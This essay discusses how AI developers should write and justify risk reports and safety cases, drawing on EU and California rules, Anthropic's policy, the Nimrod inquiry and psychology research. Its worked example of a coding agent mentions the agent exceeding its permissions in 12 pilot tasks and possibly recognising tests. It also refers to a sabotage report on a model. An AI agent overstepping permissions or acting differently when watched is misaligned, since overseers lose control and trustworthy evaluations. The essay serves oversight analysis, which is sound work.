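The strictest of three current sets of rules is the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which applies to companies that sign it. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report with a detailed justification of why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including its safety margins. The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and describe how the company decided to go ahead and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

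If one of those conditions occurs, or something else seriously undermines the justification, the signatory must update the report and record how and why it changed. A serious incident involving a similar model can be enough to require an update. The signatory must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the AI Office can interpret the results for itself. A company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but it can't delay the justification.

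By contrast, *California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law uses the word "justification" for material changes to a developer's safety framework and for redactions, not for these assessments. A developer could therefore probably comply by describing its tests and stating that the risk is low, without explaining how the tests support that conclusion.

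SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. This gives developers an indirect motive to record their reasons, since a company accused of publishing a misleading grade would want to show that the grade was reasonable when it chose it.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's voluntary policy took effect in July 2026. In it, Anthropic promises that its risk reports will reflect its reasoning about whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that system cards already covered threat models and test results. The risk reports add an overall assessment and the reasoning behind decisions to continue.

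| | Does the developer have to give reasons? | Who receives them |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Yes, with the conditions that would defeat them | The AI Office, without redactions except for national security |
| SB 53 | No, only summaries of assessments and their results | The public |
| Anthropic's policy | Yes, by its own choice | The public, with redactions |

Even the European code requires less than earlier sections recommended, because a signatory could give a detailed justification without stating how much each consideration counted.

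In February, Anthropic (2026) said it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating research, and that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a full sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 instead of relying only on its view that the model was below the threshold. This was sensible, because a subjective judgement needs more explanation than a measurement. But Anthropic also acknowledges in its current policy that developers may have very different ideas of what a good risk assessment is, and suggests that third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

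### Reasons written to fit a decision

The best-known example of a worthless written justification is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British patrol aircraft. In 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had drawn up the safety case in the preceding years, leaving about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 inquiry found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Hawkins quotes his verdict that the safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish" and "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

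Haddon-Cave still wanted engineers to write down their reasons, but he recommended calling the documents "risk cases" and making them succinct, easy to understand and the work of the people who operate the aircraft. An unexplained statement that the Nimrod was safe would have been no better and would have left the inquiry with less to examine. Still, the Nimrod example shows that a long document can reassure people who haven't checked its contents, a problem Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety".

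Research on accountability helps explain when people write this sort of document. In a 1989 experiment, Philip Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger asked people for their views on controversial issues and told some they would have to justify those views to someone else. Those who knew the other person's opinion tended to shift towards it. Those who didn't know it, and had not yet committed to a view, thought in more complex and self-critical ways. But people who had already committed to a view mostly looked for ways to defend it.

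Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the wider literature in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They concluded that people are most likely to think self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know, and who cares about accuracy and how they reached their judgement.

A developer's own report often fails the conditions about timing and unknown views. By the time the writers draft the justification, they may already have made up their minds, and they probably know which grade their managers would like. A report written for an outside reviewer who might disagree, and begun before anyone has proposed a grade, should come closer to meeting them. The studies were done in laboratories on people with little at stake, though, and commercial pressure is probably harder to resist than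 the wish to agree with a stranger.

### Greenblatt's objection to safety cases

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks the form of the document matters as well as the timing. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he argues that writing a safety case is bad for researchers' thinking because their task is to argue that a model is safe. He expects the effect to be worse at an AI company, which would probably carry on even if nobody could make a good case, and would want the case to make the company look as good as possible.

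Greenblatt would have companies publish a report of the evidence for and against risk, including incidents, broken commitments and interviews with employees. The report wouldn't have to contain a specific claim about the level of risk.

Greenblatt considers the objection that this gives up too much. Companies can avoid looking for evidence of danger, so the public may be reassured to hear "there is no compelling evidence of risk" when it ought to hear "the company can't show that this is safe", which sounds like a reason to stop. He agrees that the burden of proof should be on developers and that they should announce when they can no longer argue convincingly for safety. But he expects that asking for safety cases will mostly produce bad ones, and that these won't be enough to make anyone act.

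Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt has described the poor imitation found in much of the AI literature. This is a fair defence of the method, but Greenblatt is predicting how companies will use it, and the Nimrod case supports his prediction.

*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a post based on emails and published work, reports conflicting expert opinions on how safety cases affect researchers' thinking. Joshua Clymer expects most of their value to come from helping researchers think more clearly. Because a safety case has to cover what happens after testing, working on them led him to notice that a model might have a flaw too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. Clymer and Greenblatt, another of the experts, offer only personal experience or predictions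 as evidence.

Arguing from pros and cons avoids part of the problem because the writers have to look for cons, but they are still under pressure to give those cons little weight. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic, in its August report, several times concedes a version of one of his objections and then leaves the conclusion unchanged. If a report stated its weights, readers could see whether a concession had changed anything. Greenblatt's report without a verdict would be less prone to this kind of distortion, but readers would have to do the weighing themselves, and few have the time or knowledge to do that for a 186-page document.

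### Stated reasons and real reasons

Someone can write down reasons sincerely and still be wrong about what influenced them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported asking 52 passers-by in a shop to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The pair on the far right got 40% of the choices and the pair on the far left got 12%. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it could have had an effect.

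A company's staff might say they graded an agent "low" because of its clean pilot, when the main influence was that everyone expected the agent to launch on Monday.

One reply is that if the stated reasons are true and strong enough, they support the grade whatever caused people to choose it. Similarly, a proof is still valid if the mathematician first guessed the theorem in a dream. This reply is correct as far as the present grade goes, and it is why reviewers should examine the argument more than the motives behind it.

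The reply is weaker when people rely on stated reasons to predict what the company will do next. If the launch date was the real reason for the grade, the grade may stay at "low" even when the stated reasons no longer hold. The company can guard against this by writing down beforehand which findings would change the grade, as signatories of the European code must do for their justifications. Outsiders can then check whether the company changes the grade when one of those findings appears.

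### Judgements that get worse when people explain them

In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked 49 students to taste five strawberry jams. Experts for an American consumer magazine had ranked the jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating them, while the others answered questions on an unrelated subject. The average correlation between students' ratings and the experts' ranking was 0.55 for students who gave no reasons and 0.11 for those who did.

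The second experiment was closer to weighing pros and cons. Wilson and Schooler compared students' choices of psychology courses with the opinions of students who had already taken the courses. One group analysed the reasons for their preferences, and another considered how each piece of information about every course affected them. Both groups' choices agreed less with those opinions than a control group's did.

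Wilson and Schooler gave a different explanation for each group. People who analyse their reasons concentrate on whatever is easy to put into words, which may not be what matters. People who assess many attributes find something good and something bad about every option, so the options seem more alike. If the second effect also occurs in safety grading, long lists of considerations would pull grades towards the middle of the scale.

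In 1989, Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict students' grades from a mixture of useful and irrelevant facts. The irrelevant facts made predictions less extreme, especially among people who expected to justify their answers. Those people paid attention to more of the information, whether or not it was useful. This is another reason to drop irrelevant considerations before anyone weighs the rest.

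These findings don't apply directly to judgements of risk. Students usually know which jam they like without working it out, and the experts' ranking was partly a matter of taste, but nobody has an immediate sense of how often a new coding agent will cause an outage. The students were also judging only for themselves, while the company needs a judgement that others can check.

But some expertise is hard to put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that we know more than we can tell, and gave recognising a face as an example. Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler reported in 1990 that people who described a bank robber's face were later worse at picking him out of a line-up. Dozens of laboratories repeated the experiment for a study published in 2014. Describing the face reduced correct identifications by about 16 percentage points when people did it just before the line-up, but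 by only about 4 when they did it 20 minutes before.

Joseph Melcher and Schooler found in 1996 that describing a wine made regular drinkers without formal training worse at recognising it afterwards. It did not impair recognition in trained experts, who had a vocabulary for what they tasted. Training engineers to use shared, precise terms for how agents fail might similarly let them explain their judgements without making those judgements worse.

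It also matters whether the unspoken skill is real. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that it deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to learn from and the expert has had the chance to learn its patterns. Someone who has reviewed thousands of code changes and later seen which ones caused trouble may meet both conditions. But nobody can yet have learned this way to recognise an AI system that will cause a catastrophe.

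The company can let some judgements stand without a full explanation, as long as it labels them as such. For example, a critic can weigh the fact that four senior reviewers thought the agent's database changes looked fragile, and that three of the four have been right about this before, even if the reviewers can't say what they noticed.

### Do structured judgements turn out better?

People can be held accountable for how they reached a judgement, by having to write out their reasons, or for whether it was right, by having their results recorded. In early experiments, the first kind mostly worked better. In 1996, for example, Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates found that people's probability judgements improved in some respects when they expected to explain their procedure, but not when they expected their accuracy to be assessed.

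A much larger study partly reversed this. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (2017), Welton Chang and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to be accountable for their process, their results, both or neither. After ten months, all three accountable groups had done better than the group with no accountability. Accountability for results improved accuracy more than accountability for process, and the gap grew over time. But people accountable for their process shared knowledge more effectively, which helped others forecast well. The group accountable for both was more accurate than the process group and shared knowledge better than the results group.

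These forecasters soon found out whether they had been right, which rarely happens with the risk of catastrophe. Without results, the only option is to hold people to account for their process. The company does have some results, such as monthly counts of oversteps, and it should record forecasts of them alongside its reasons.

The closest professional parallel to a graded safety judgement may be the assessment of whether an offender will reoffend. In a method called structured professional judgement, the assessor rates a fixed list of risk factors and then chooses an overall grade, often low, moderate or high, without a formula. Karl Hanson and Kelly Morton-Bourgon (2009) compared this with other methods in a meta-analysis of 118 studies of sexual offenders. They measured how far apart each method placed those who went on to commit another sexual offence and those who did not, in standard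 deviations:

| Method | Separation |
|---|---|
| Formula based on past outcomes | 0.67 |
| Structured list, then an overall judgement | 0.46 |
| Unstructured judgement | 0.42 |

Formulas did best, as in the research on prediction described earlier. The structured list was barely better than no structure, but only a few of the studies tested it.

Job interviews show a much bigger benefit. Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated in 2022 that structured interviews correlate with later job performance at 0.42, compared with 0.19 for unstructured ones. In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every candidate the same questions and scores the answers the same way, so the structure changes what the interviewer learns. Listing considerations might likewise help the company most by prompting someone to ask a question nobody had asked, such as how many seconds the reviewer has for each change.

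Intelligence agencies have a method that closely resembles a written weighing of pros and cons. In analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA, analysts put the possible explanations in the columns of a table and the evidence in the rows. They mark whether each item is consistent with each explanation, and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. Heuer hoped this would counter confirmation bias.

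Tests of the method have been disappointing. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami studied 50 British analysts from the same intake. Some had just been trained in the method, and the rest used whatever approach they liked. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its final probabilities were slightly less accurate and less consistent. The researchers reduced the average error by 61% by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging across analysts.

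Dhami, Ian Belton and Mandel reported in 2019 that the method had mixed effects on confirmation bias and that some analysts did not follow all its steps. In a smaller study in 2008, Paul Lehner and colleagues found that it reduced the bias only among people without experience of intelligence analysis.

These results are evidence against the claim that a table of pros and cons will by itself make the company's grade more accurate. Such tables may still be useful, because the researchers measured the accuracy of the person filling in the table and didn't test whether a second person could use it to find a mistake. The success of averaging also suggests that the company should ask several people for separate estimates and combine them, and treat the written reasons mainly as something for others to check.

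### Whether safety cases work

*Safety Cases*, a 2020 review by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, found that research on the effects of safety cases was weak, even though they had been in use for decades. The most thorough study, by David Rinehart and colleagues for NASA, relied on interviews and on literature with little systematic evidence. Reports from large projects such as the Channel Tunnel were "little more than detailed anecdotes".

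Habli and colleagues think the useful question is whether, and when, safety cases do better than alternatives such as detailed rules for a particular industry or a simple log of hazards. A safety case almost certainly has some effect, since it costs money that a company could have spent on other safety work.

Habli and colleagues outline a study that would compare a structured safety case for aircraft software with a hazard log and with the standard certification documents. Researchers would first ask whether engineers understood the software's failures better, and then count safety incidents over five years. Habli and colleagues suggest that a more rigorous argument might make little difference for ordinary wheel brakes but reduce incidents for an aircraft that taxis by itself. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits a British military guideline that the argument should be more extensive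 when the problem and the solution are less familiar, as both are with AI agents.

*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* quotes Buhl and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that there was still little evidence that safety cases are effective, although most practitioners believe they are. The later studies described above, such as Viger's work with eight practitioners, tested tools for writing better arguments but did not test whether systems with better arguments have fewer accidents.

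Habli and colleagues also suggest that safety cases may work by making engineers understand their system better, which might not happen if software wrote the case. If they are right, a company that had a language model draft its entire justification could get an excellent document but lose much of the benefit of writing one.

### Cost

Clymer points out that safety cases in industries such as nuclear power can run to hundreds of pages and be very slow to review. He thinks that AI companies could already write comprehensive safety cases, but that publishing them is more work than it is worth and that risk reports are a better aim for now. Writing a document also takes time that safety staff could spend fixing problems.

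The effort put into a written justification should depend on what is at stake. The European code lets smaller companies give less detail, and Haddon-Cave wanted short documents partly because people read them. For the coding agent, suppose five people each spend a day on the grade. The ten reviewers will spend 1,300 working days checking changes over the six months, so the written justification adds about 0.4% to the staff time this safeguard already takes.

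### The record for the coding agent

The company could use those five days as follows:

1. **Before anyone proposes a grade**, the five people learn that they will have to explain their reasoning to an outside reviewer whose opinion they don't know.
2. **Each writes down a private estimate** of the expected number of incidents, without giving reasons.
3. **Together they write the justification**, with each consideration, its weight and the finding that would change it.
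4. **They compare the result with the private estimates.** If four of the five had privately expected more than five incidents, a written case for "moderate" has probably left something out.
5. **They record forecasts** that they can check within a month.

The central part of the record would fit on one page:

| Consideration | Weight and reason | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent behaved well under observation | Moderate: the tasks were routine, and it may have recognised some tests | 20,000 harder tasks without serious damage |
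| Reviewers caught 45 of 50 planted changes | Strong, but only for damage that passes through review | A lower catch rate on subtler changes |
| The previous model did no serious damage | Weak: nobody has listed what changed | A list showing that the changes were minor |
| The agent exceeded its permissions in 12 tasks | Moderate: harmless so far, but review may come too late to stop it | Permissions that the system enforces, or an overstep that does harm |

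Below the table, the company would list the three numbers behind the 1.18, who accepted each one, and any dissent. The pilot's rate implies that the agent will exceed its permissions about 60 times in six months, so the forecast might be about ten times in the first month. If it happens 40 times that month, the company will know within weeks that the pilot was a poor guide to the harder work, and it can use the record to find which entries depended on the pilot.
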